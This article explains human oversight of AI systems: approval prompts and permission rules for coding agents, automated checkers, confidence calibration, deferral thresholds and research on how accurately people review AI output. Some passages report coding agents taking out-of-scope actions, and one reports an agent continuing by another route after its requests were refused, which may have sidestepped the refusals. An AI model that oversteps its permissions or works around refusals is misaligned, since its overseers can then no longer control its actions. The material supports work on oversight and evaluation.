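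Codex and Claude Code already give the agent reasons for a refusal, though these come from an automated reviewer rather than a person. Trębacz and colleagues found that after a refusal with a rationale, Codex found an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent stops after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, and a person has to decide. The reasons affect only the current run unless someone stores them.

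A plain "no" can also block less than the person intended. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a programmer who had refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the programmer couldn't tell whether that approach respected the refusals. The programmer might have meant "don't use this command" or "don't do this at all", but a "no" button records both the same way. Salerno and colleagues want tools to offer the two as separate choices.

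Written limits can prevent out-of-scope proposals. Yang and colleagues reran 128 tasks on each of three coding agents with the limits stated in the request, and none of the 384 runs produced an out-of-scope proposal. This is a best case, because the limits came from the benchmark's answer key. A person writing down a reason after refusing a proposal would probably leave out some of the limits.

A stop tells a learner even less than a refusal, since it may not concern any particular action. In Anthropic's data, as The Decoder reports, people gave these reasons for interrupting Claude Code:

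- 32% wanted to supply missing technical context or corrections.
- 17% found the agent slow, hanging or excessive.
- 7% had received enough help to continue on their own.
- 7% wanted to take the next step themselves.
- 5% had changed their requirements.

At least 19% of the stops were therefore unrelated to any mistake by the agent. When the agent did make a mistake, it may have done so several steps before the stop, and the log doesn't record what it should have done instead. A developer who wants to learn from stops has to ask the person who stopped the agent or look at what that person did next.

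### How one approval becomes a standing rule

Many approval prompts offer a "don't ask again" button. Strands Agents, another toolkit for building agents, lets a person answer "trust" to approve the current action and every later use of the same tool in that session, according to its guide *Human in the Loop*. OpenAI's toolkit has a similar setting. Answering this way doesn't change the model's weights, but it lets the system take later actions that nobody has reviewed. If an employee clicks "trust" on a €20 payment, a €20,000 payment can go through later in the session without a prompt, unless another rule stops it.

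Such rules are common and often very broad. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule by June 2026 that allows some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow commands that start a programming language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything because the agent can write a program and run it. It also says 62% of users have clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode. Trębacz and colleagues also found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff allowed every command beginning with "python". Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules so that those commands still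 go through its checker.

Rules that people set in advance don't necessarily protect them better than approving every action. Yan asked 35 participants to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were prompted about, compared with 40% among people who had to approve everything. Overall, the group with rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the overreaching actions. The comparison of approval rates isn't fully randomized, because people with rules were prompted only about actions they had set to "ask".

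Software can also infer a rule from repeated approvals. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that uses a small statistical model to decide when to ask the programmer. The model uses 13 features of a proposed action, including the size of the change and the numbers of past approvals and refusals, and it updates after every decision. Five approvals of changes to a minor file make later prompts about that file less likely, while three refusals of changes to a more sensitive file make prompts about it more likely. In a small test with an invented history of cautious decisions, the agent asked at all four points that a judge model marked as needing a check, while Claude Code with written rules asked at two of them.

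In the same test, Hedwig took an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that the programmer wanted fewer check-ins. A typical Claude Code user approves 97% of prompts, which would exceed that threshold. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so a system that learns this way can treat inattention as permission. Once the prompts stop, the programmer also has fewer chances to refuse an action and correct the rule.

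### Keeping human approval for high-stakes actions

Even an inattentive reviewer can be worth paying for if a mistake would be expensive enough. Suppose each approval costs €3 of an employee's time and 1% of actions are dangerous. If employees block 13.6% of the dangerous ones, approval is worth its cost if a dangerous action would cost more than 3 / (0.01 × 0.136), or about €2,200. If they block 75.8%, as with the fuller display, the threshold falls to about €400. This ignores the cost of wrongly refusing safe actions.

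The case for human approval is weaker when an automated check already runs. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers blocked only six commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Human approval adds much more if the person has information the checker lacks, such as who owns a set of files or which account is under investigation. Most of the actions that Yang and colleagues' checkers missed broke rules that depend on such information.

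Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers depend on). In its earlier article, it reported that auto mode's checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. It also said that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

Systems can protect people's attention by limiting which actions require it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing that lets agents read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. Agents always need approval to submit a workflow or to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, even if the user has turned off routine prompts. The home directory rule prevents an agent from changing its own permission settings without approval. Strands Agents similarly lets developers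 mark tools for which "trust" has no effect.

The prompts that remain also have to show more than a command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in current products show the raw command on a single line. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, most of the improvement with a fuller display came from the extra information, and the added benefit of organizing it around the action's overall effect was uncertain. Volunteers took a median of 33 seconds with the fuller display and 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt. The extra 17 seconds would be hard to justify for hundreds of routine commands a day, but it is a short delay before a large payment or the deletion of a customer database.

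## Choosing which outputs a person reviews

Reviewing all 10,000 of the insurer's daily claims costs more than the errors it prevents, so reviewers should see only some of them. To choose which ones, the software must estimate how likely each decision is to be wrong. The usual estimate is the model's confidence score, which is easy to obtain but often misleading.

### Where confidence scores come from

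A classifier computes a raw number for each possible answer. Softmax then turns these numbers into shares that add up to 100%, by raising e to the power of each number and dividing each result by their sum. If the insurer's model computes 2 for "pay" and 0 for "refuse", the share for "pay", used as the confidence score, is e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. Training raises the share of the labeled answer. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the model will be right on 88% of the claims that score 88%.

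A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for each possible next token. Developers can use these probabilities as a confidence score or get one in other ways.

| Signal | How the software gets it | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Averages the probabilities of the tokens in the answer | None |
| Stated confidence | Asks the model for a number, such as "80% sure" | A few more tokens |
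| Self-assessment, or P(True) | Shows the model its own answer and reads the probability of "true" against "false" | One more pass through the model |
| Agreement | Asks the same question several times and counts matching answers | A full answer for each repeat |
| Internal-state probe | Feeds numbers from inside the model into a small classifier trained on answers known to be right or wrong | Very little per answer, but it needs labeled answers and access to the model's internals |

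According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model can have reliable token probabilities and unreliable stated confidence, or the reverse, so the two signals aren't interchangeable.

### Calibration and ranking

Scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that about 90% of the decisions scored at 90% are correct. Developers check this by sorting test cases into bands and comparing the average score in each band with the share of right answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each band:

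ECE = Σ (cases in band / all cases) × |accuracy in band − average score in band|

Suppose the insurer's scores average 99%, 95% and 80% in the high, middle and low bands, but the decisions are right 98%, 88% and 60% of the time. The ECE is 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × 7 + 0.05 × 20, or 2.85 percentage points. It is small because most claims fall in the high band, where the scores are only one point too high on average. In the middle band, the scores imply a 5% error rate, but the actual rate is 12%.

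Calibrated scores can also be useless for choosing cases. If every claim had a score of 94.6%, the insurer's overall accuracy, the scores would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help reviewers decide which claims to check first. AUROC measures how well scores rank answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance.

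Both measures depend heavily on how developers read the score. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the token probabilities of fixed answers from five open language models in different contexts. The average token score was 15% when the answer followed only the question, and 73% when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout, so it looked better than token probability in the first context and worse in the second.

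Training also changes the scores. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) found that fine-tuning on examples with the right answers cut one model's calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while training with rewards or preferences made models overconfident. Calibration can also differ between groups of users. On a multiple-choice test in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), stated confidence and token probability were about equally well calibrated in English, but in African languages the expected calibration error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. The insurer would therefore need to recheck its scores after each new model version or prompt change, and separately for each language its customers use.

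### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a decision is wrong, d the share of errors that reviewers catch, L the cost of an uncaught error and c the cost of a review. A review saves p × d × L on average, so it is worth doing when

p × d × L > c, or equivalently p > c / (d × L).

For the insurer, the cut-off is an error probability of 3 / (0.8 × 50), or 7.5%. If the scores are calibrated, reviewers should see every claim with a confidence below 92.5%.

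| Claims | Share wrong | Cost of review | Errors caught | Saved by catching them | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 with low confidence | 40% | €1,500 | 160 | €8,000 | €6,500 gain |
| 1,500 with middle confidence | 12% | €4,500 | 144 | €7,200 | €2,700 gain |
| 8,000 with high confidence | 2% | €24,000 | 128 | €6,400 | €17,600 loss |

Reviewing the 2,000 less certain claims costs €6,000, catches 304 errors and leaves 236. Those 236 errors cost €11,800, which brings the total to €17,800 a day, compared with €27,000 for no review and €35,400 for reviewing everything. Reviewing the other 8,000 claims would cost €24,000 and save only €6,400.

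These are averages for whole bands. A claim near the bottom of the high-confidence band might have a 9% chance of being wrong, in which case it should be reviewed. Errors in the scores matter most near the cut-off. If the middle band's scores average 95%, as in the calibration example, most of its claims could go out unreviewed, and the insurer could lose up to €2,700 a day without noticing. It can avoid this by using the error rate it has measured for claims with similar scores instead of taking the score at face value.

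The cut-off also depends on the cost of an error. If an error on a large claim costs €500, the cut-off falls to 0.75%, and even claims in the high-confidence band are worth reviewing. If an error costs €3, no claim is worth reviewing.

In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives a version of the rule in which a reviewed output still has a fixed chance r of being wrong. Review is then worthwhile only if p > r + c/L. This accounts for reviewers who introduce errors into correct outputs. With r at 2%, reviewing the insurer's high-confidence claims would achieve nothing on average, even if review cost nothing.

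### A cut-off that sends most cases to people

Developers often set the cut-off for review at a round number instead of calculating it. *RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) describes a classifier for defects in steel surfaces that was right on 268 of 270 test images. The system sent an image to a person if the classifier's confidence was below 0.90, or if its confidence in the two most likely defects differed by less than 0.10. This rule sent 237 of the 270 images (88%) to review.

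| Confidence | Images | Wrong | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 14 | 2 | Sent to a person |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 223 | 0 | Sent to a person |
| 0.90 and above | 33 | 0 | Decided automatically |

The scores were too low, averaging 80% in the middle group even though every classification there was right. A cut-off of 0.60 would have caught both errors with 14 reviews instead of 237. But choosing 0.60 from these results would mean relying on only two errors, and on clean images. When Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya added mild blur, noise and changes in brightness, accuracy fell from 99% to 88%, and stronger distortion reduced it to below 40%. A factory would need to set the cut-off using images from its own cameras.

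A confidence cut-off works much better when the scores separate right outputs from wrong ones. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) classified peer reviews of scientific papers as written by people, polished by a language model or generated entirely by one. Its confidence averaged 0.91 for right classifications and 0.72 for wrong ones. With a cut-off of 0.80, the software classified 79% of the texts by itself and was right on 94.7% of those.

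A perfect record above the cut-off is weak evidence of a very low error rate when the sample is small. The system was correct on all 33 steel images it decided automatically, but the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy extends down to 89%. Lonkar calculates that showing an error rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 2,995 independent cases with no errors. Claims from the same repair firm, or pages from the same bank statement, aren't independent, so a test on real data would need more cases.

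### The reject option and the middle band

Letting a classifier decline to answer is a much older idea than language models. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to C.-K. Chow in 1957, and later work usually starts from Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Under Chow's rule, the classifier rejects a case if the probability of its most likely answer is below 1 − c, where c is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. For the insurer, c would be 3/50, so the rule would send claims below 94% confidence to a person. The insurer's cut-off is lower, at 92.5%, because its reviewers miss a fifth of the errors, which makes each review less valuable.

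Chow's rule needs correct probabilities only near the cut-off. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with c at 0.2, so the classifier answers "yes" whenever the probability is above 80%, whether it is 88% or 96%. The rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly wrong. For that case, *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes a proposal to set a separate threshold for each class.

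*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two reasons for a model to reject a case instead of answering. A case is ambiguous if the available information fits more than one answer. For example, two burst-pipe claims may look identical on the form although only one customer had neglected the pipe. More training data of the same kind won't separate them. A case is novel if it resembles nothing in the training data, such as the first claim for a fire in a home battery. The model may give a novel case a high score, because softmax always divides 100% among the answers the model was trained to give. Some systems therefore run each case through a separate filter first, which compares it with the training data and sends unfamiliar cases straight to a person. Such a filter doesn't use the model's output, so it can't detect ambiguity.

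For yes-or-no decisions, Chow's rule sets two thresholds, and a person reviews the cases in the band between them. Suppose the insurer's model estimates the chance that a claim is invalid. With the costs above, the software pays claims below 7.5%, refuses those above 92.5% and sends the rest to a reviewer. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) shows how to choose the thresholds when reviewers can handle only a fixed number of cases. It assumes that scores are calibrated and reviewers are always right. Under these assumptions, reviewing a case with score p prevents an error with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. That probability is highest when p is 50%, so the band should widen outward from 50% until it contains as many cases as the reviewers can handle.

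The band moves if the two kinds of error have different costs. Suppose paying an invalid claim costs the insurer €200 and refusing a valid one still costs €50. Without reviewers, the software should refuse any claim with more than a 20% chance of being invalid, and a review is most valuable at 20%. The band now runs from about 1.9% to 92.5%.

The best band to review also depends on how success is measured. Many developers use F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are positive with the share of positive cases that the system finds. Muric and Minton note that the best cut-off for F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. If the highest F1 is 0.6, the cut-off is 30%, so the most useful reviews are near 30% rather than 50%. In their simulations of 10,000 cases, lowering the bottom threshold increased the number of positives found, but moving the top one had little effect.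 An insurer that counted only the invalid claims it stopped would have no reason to review likely refusals, although those reviews protect customers with valid claims.

### Deferring to a person who is more likely to be right

A person may do no better than the model on an output with a low confidence score. Suppose the model has an 85% chance of being right about both a hail claim and a burst-pipe claim, while reviewers are right about 80% of hail claims, which depend on photographs of roofs, and 99% of burst-pipe claims. If the reviewer's decision replaces the model's, reviewing the burst-pipe claim raises the chance of a correct decision by 14 percentage points, which is worth €7 and costs €3. Reviewing the hail claim makes an error more likely. A rule that sends every claim with a confidence score below 92.5% to a reviewer would send both.

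Learning to defer is a method for training a model to make this distinction. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that the fewest errors result from deferring whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. To train such a system, they add one more possible output, "defer", to the model's ordinary answers. For each past case, training minimizes

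−log P(right answer) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log P(defer).

Training raises the probability of the right answer on every case. It also raises the probability of deferring to the expert on cases the expert got right, so the model learns both the task and the expert's strengths from the same cases.

Training a model together with the option to defer to an expert can work better than training it alone, estimating the expert's accuracy separately and comparing the two. Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which the data contain a large group of cases that the expert always gets right and a smaller group that the expert doesn't. The model can only separate answers with a straight line, which would work for the small group but not for the large one. If the model is trained alone on all the cases, the best compromise separates neither group properly. Training it with the option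 to defer lets it fit the small group and leave the large one to the expert.

The advantage should shrink for a powerful model with plenty of data, since it can improve on one group without getting worse on another. The method also needs past cases that include both the reviewer's decision and the right answer. Many companies record only the reviewer's decision and treat it as the right answer, so their data can't show when the reviewer was wrong.

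The retailer Wayfair uses a related method to check whether a photograph can serve as a product's main image. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that predicts whether a language model will judge the image correctly with and without extended reasoning. If both attempts are likely to fail, a person decides. Human review matters here because extended reasoning raised the language model's accuracy only from 68.0% to 69.3% on 1,405 test images, and both attempts were wrong for about a fifth of them.

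Wayfair's router sent 21.7% of the images to people and reached 82.8% accuracy, but that figure counts every human decision as correct. On the images the software decided alone, accuracy was about 78%. A simpler router based on the language model's own confidence did almost as well, with 82.0% accuracy and 20.0% of images sent to people. The benefit was clearer in computing costs. Wayfair's router saved 66% of the cost of always using extended reasoning, and the simpler one saved 55%.

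### Limits on reviewers' time

If the insurer's reviewers can handle only 1,200 claims a day, they should take the 500 low-confidence claims and 700 from the middle band, which would catch about 227 errors instead of 304. Each further middle-band review would cost €3 and save €4.80 on average, so the insurer should hire more reviewers if it can.

A queue makes the calculation harder because each new case delays those behind it. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add this delay to the cost of a review, so the best cut-off depends on the length of the queue. If one more claim in a long queue causes €4 worth of delay for other customers, the insurer's cut-off rises from 7.5% to (3 + 4) / 40, or 17.5%. The insurer should then stop sending average middle-band claims to reviewers until the queue shortens. In tests on medical exam questions, allowing for the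 queue made no difference when experts could answer each question before the next arrived, but it greatly reduced costs when they couldn't keep up.

Saketos and colleagues also deal with a new system whose error rates nobody has measured. The system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it. If the first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the system may treat that level as safe and stop sending such answers to experts, so it gets no feedback that would correct the mistake. Their method avoids this by using a cautious estimate of accuracy that starts at zero and rises as reviews accumulate, so experts review many answers early on and fewer later.

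### Errors made with high confidence

After the insurer's reviewers have checked the 2,000 less certain claims, 236 errors remain, 160 of them in the high-confidence band. Moving the cut-off to reach those 160 would mean reviewing many more claims for each error found. A language model's confidence can be a much worse guide to its errors. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on users' own devices and found that its stated confidence averaged about 99%. The AUROC of that confidence score was 0.529 on one task and 0.519 on another, so using it to choose answers for review would be little better than choosing at random.

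A model can be confidently wrong because it lacks information. If a policy's definition of "flood" includes rising groundwater and the model has never seen that definition, it may confidently give the same wrong answer every time. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested questions of this kind and found that stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.66. After the model received the definition, its stated confidence flagged errors well, but the definition also changed which questions it got wrong.

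Repeating the question or changing it slightly may not help reviewers find confident wrong answers either. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) measured how much a model's internal numbers changed after small changes to the input. Confident wrong answers weren't clearly more sensitive to these changes than confident right ones.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) looked for a better signal inside the model. Three language models with eight to nine billion weights answered about 6,100 questions on company filings, such as what percentage a firm's revenue had changed by. Wang had them answer questions eight more times and counted an answer as confident if all eight repeats agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong. Wang then trained probes on the models' internal numbers to predict whether an answer was right. One probe used the numbers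 from while the model was answering, and another used those from just before it began.

The table shows how many errors reviewers would see if they checked the most suspicious 20% of answers. The last three columns cover only the confident errors. The combined signal is a classifier trained on P(True) and three measures of token probability.

| Model | All errors, P(True) | All errors, probe during answer | Confident errors, P(True) | Confident errors, combined signal | Confident errors, probes |
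|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 45% | 23% | 25% | 38–40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 38% | 7% | 11% | 26–30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 44% | 22% | 22% | 33–34% |

Signals from the models' outputs caught 7% to 25% of the confident errors, and the probes caught 26% to 40%. Checking a random 20% of answers would catch about 20% of any kind of error. Output signals were therefore barely useful against confident errors for two of the models, and they did worse than chance for Llama because they sent reviewers to answers that looked uncertain.

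The probes outperformed output signals most on answers with the wrong sign and on errors where the model read the right figures but applied the wrong operation. They didn't carry over well to another set of financial questions, where AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, so each new task needs its own labeled answers. They also require access to the model's internals, which companies that use a model through an API usually don't have. Wang tested only small models and numerical answers, and larger models may behave differently.

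A company without that access can compare answers from different models. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that when a model consistently repeated an answer, other models disagreed with it more if it was wrong. This comparison helps when one model makes an error that the others don't. It's unlikely to help with the flood example, because no model has seen the policy's definition. Only a person who knows the policy, or a copy of the definition in the prompt, would reveal the error. The insurer also needs to review a small random sample of high-confidence claims, since otherwise it wouldn't know that 2% of them are wrong.

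### The riskiest output isn't always the one to review

The review rule multiplies the chance of an error by the share of errors that reviewers catch, and that share can vary from claim to claim. Suppose one claim has a 40% chance of being wrong, but the documents that would settle it are missing, so a reviewer would fix 10% of errors. A review saves 0.4 × 0.1 × €50, or €2, and isn't worth €3. Another claim has a 15% chance of being wrong, but a reviewer can compare the payout with the limit in the policy, and so would fix 95% of errors. Reviewing it saves about €7.

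Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking outputs by

chance of being wrong × ease of repair × impact / cost of review.

One experiment compared ranking answers for review by risk alone with ranking them by review value. It used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, and reviewers could check 144. The risk ranking left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and the review-value ranking left 60.0%. But after repairs, 88.1% of the wrong answers remained under the risk ranking and 71.6% under the review-value ranking, because the review-value ranking had picked about 102 errors that the source documents could fix and the risk ranking had picked about 43.

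No people took part in this test. Park and colleagues assigned each type of error an ease of repair and used fixed rules to decide which errors counted as repaired. They treated a wrong number in a financial answer as repairable because the right one was in the table, but never treated a conclusion that contradicted the evidence as repairable. The result shows that the choice of ranking matters, but how much it would help a real team depends on whether the repairability estimates are right.

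However, the ranking left more serious errors unreviewed, and exposure weighted by severity was about 12 percentage points higher than under the risk ranking. Wrong conclusions had the highest severity but a low score for ease of repair. The test gave no credit for stopping an answer that a reviewer couldn't repair. In practice, an insurance employee who can't work out the right payout can hold the payment and ask the customer for the missing documents. A large, doubtful claim may therefore deserve a review even if nobody can correct it that day.

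## How accurately people review AI outputs

The insurer's figures so far assume that reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see and never spoil a right decision. In experiments, people often catch fewer errors than that, and they also change right answers to wrong ones. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measure the two mistakes separately:

undercorrection rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs reviewed

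overcorrection rate = right outputs changed / all right outputs reviewed

Of the 2,000 claims the insurer's reviewers see each day, 380 are wrong and 1,620 are right. The reviewers accept 76 of the wrong ones, an undercorrection rate of 20%. If they also changed 5% of the right ones, they would create 81 new errors, more than the 76 they missed.

Neither rate can be calculated from an ordinary review log, because the log records "confirmed" both when a reviewer accepts a correct output and when they miss an error. The calculation requires independent knowledge of the right answers, so researchers usually test reviewers on cases that experts have already labeled. Overall accuracy isn't enough to judge a reviewer, since one who accepted all 2,000 claims without reading them would be right 81% of the time.

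### Why people accept wrong outputs

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, whatever its source. A reviewer who would have calculated a payout of €900 unaided might settle on €500 after seeing the model's €400. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the errors that result from automation bias into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they overlook a problem that the machine didn't flag.

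Radiologists can follow wrong AI suggestions and miss cancers that an AI fails to mark. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, while very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. In another experiment, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI had failed to mark was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

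The size of the effect in practice is uncertain, because both experiments contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see and no patient depended on the answers. The effect also isn't limited to AI advice, since Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Knowing about AI doesn't seem to be enough protection, as 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on it still reasoned worse after seeing wrong suggestions. That trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

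### When flagging an error means fixing it

In most review software, confirming an output takes one click and changing it takes more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested what this does to reviewers. They recruited 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure that had supposedly come from an AI, and said whether the figure was right. The researchers had in fact written the figures themselves, so that they could control the errors. They varied three things at random:

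- Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they flagged one as wrong. The others only had to flag it.
- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 for being among the most accurate 10%.

Everyone then judged the same seven tables, four of which contained wrong figures. People who had to supply the right figure when they flagged an error flagged less often, so they missed more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who only had to flag errors. That difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for age, attitudes to AI and other characteristics.

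Whether requiring a little extra work before a change helps a company depends on how often its model is right. At the insurer, each percentage-point increase in undercorrection leaves about four more errors a day, while each percentage-point decrease in overcorrection prevents about 16. The extra work could therefore reduce the total number of errors, though more of the model's own mistakes would remain.

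The first three figures had no measurable effect on later judgments, and neither did the bonus. People who were skeptical of AI were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors. But most of the figures in this test were wrong, so someone who rejected all seven would have scored 57%. Skeptics might be less accurate at the insurer, where 81% of the reviewed decisions are right.

Participants caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke one of the definitions in the instructions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they can't say how many of these mistakes people would have made on their own.

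Making corrections can also change what reviewers think of a system. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had people check software that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Those who had to adjust the boxes trusted the software less and thought it less accurate than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. Everyone thought the software was getting worse, although its accuracy never changed. The effect didn't appear when people adjusted which words best indicated a text's topic, a task with no single right answer. Reviewers' impressions are therefore a poor way to judge whether a new version of a model has improved.

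### How suggestions change the labels

When a question has more than one reasonable answer, AI suggestions can change which one counts as correct. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 people, who labeled excerpts from community conversations. The main test used 200 excerpts about health and vaccination in New York and 20 possible labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups saw no suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as text beside the excerpt or already highlighted on the form.

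People chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had given when they didn't see its suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they did. With suggestions, they applied the label "basing decisions on data" to 19 excerpts instead of 4, which would change a researcher's conclusions about why people got vaccinated. They also took longer, at 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 without suggestions, partly because the software also asked whether the suggestions were helpful. But they felt more confident in their answers.

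Schroeder and colleagues then used each set of human labels to test GPT-4. They measured its performance with F1, which for a single label is

F1 = 2 × matches / (times the model gave the label + times people gave it).

Suppose the model gives a label to 20 excerpts, people working alone give it to 10, and 6 excerpts get it from both. F1 is 12/30, or 0.40. If people see the model's suggestions first and give the label to 18 excerpts, 16 of them the same as the model's, F1 is 32/38, or 0.84, even though the model's output hasn't changed.

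| Label | GPT-4's F1, people worked alone | GPT-4's F1, people saw its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Discussion of post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Average of all 20 labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The largest gain was 0.56, for "health education and support". Some of the changed labels may have been improvements, since people working alone could have missed things that GPT-4 detected. The experiment can't show whether they were, because the task has no agreed right answers. But a developer who tests a model on labels that the model suggested will overestimate how well it matches people's independent judgment.

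*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that good suggestions help novices, but it provides little evidence about how well novices catch bad ones. Students classified tweets about pandemic measures, including some that experts had already labeled. On those tweets, students without suggestions were right 71% of the time, and students with suggestions from a fixed model were right 91% of the time. The students with suggestions accepted about 73% of all suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, so they weren't growing more careless. However, the model had been trained on the same expert-labeled tweets, and 97% of its suggestions for them were right, so the students would have scored higher by accepting every one.

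### When a person and an AI do worse than one alone

Reviewers improve a system only if they fix more errors than they introduce. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

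The result depended on who was stronger. If people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). If the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's (g = −0.54). One of the studies shows both patterns with the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
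| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

For every 100 bird images, people fixed at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors. For every 100 hotel reviews, their changes to the AI's answers caused four more errors than they fixed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, as the insurer's reviewers do.

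*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyze 420 later papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but those studies may have differed in other ways too.

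Sánchez describes a medical trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases and scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points higher than the doctors who used it. If a company's model is that much better than its reviewers, sending them the model's least certain outputs may still help, but letting them overrule it freely probably won't.

Results can be much better in a well-designed process. In the MASAI trial, which randomized about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening program, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Their reading workload was also 44% lower. Sánchez suggests that such tasks suit AI because a doctor can easily check a marked spot on an image, whereas checking a diagnosis requires much of the reasoning needed to make one.

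### Whether reviewers lose their skill

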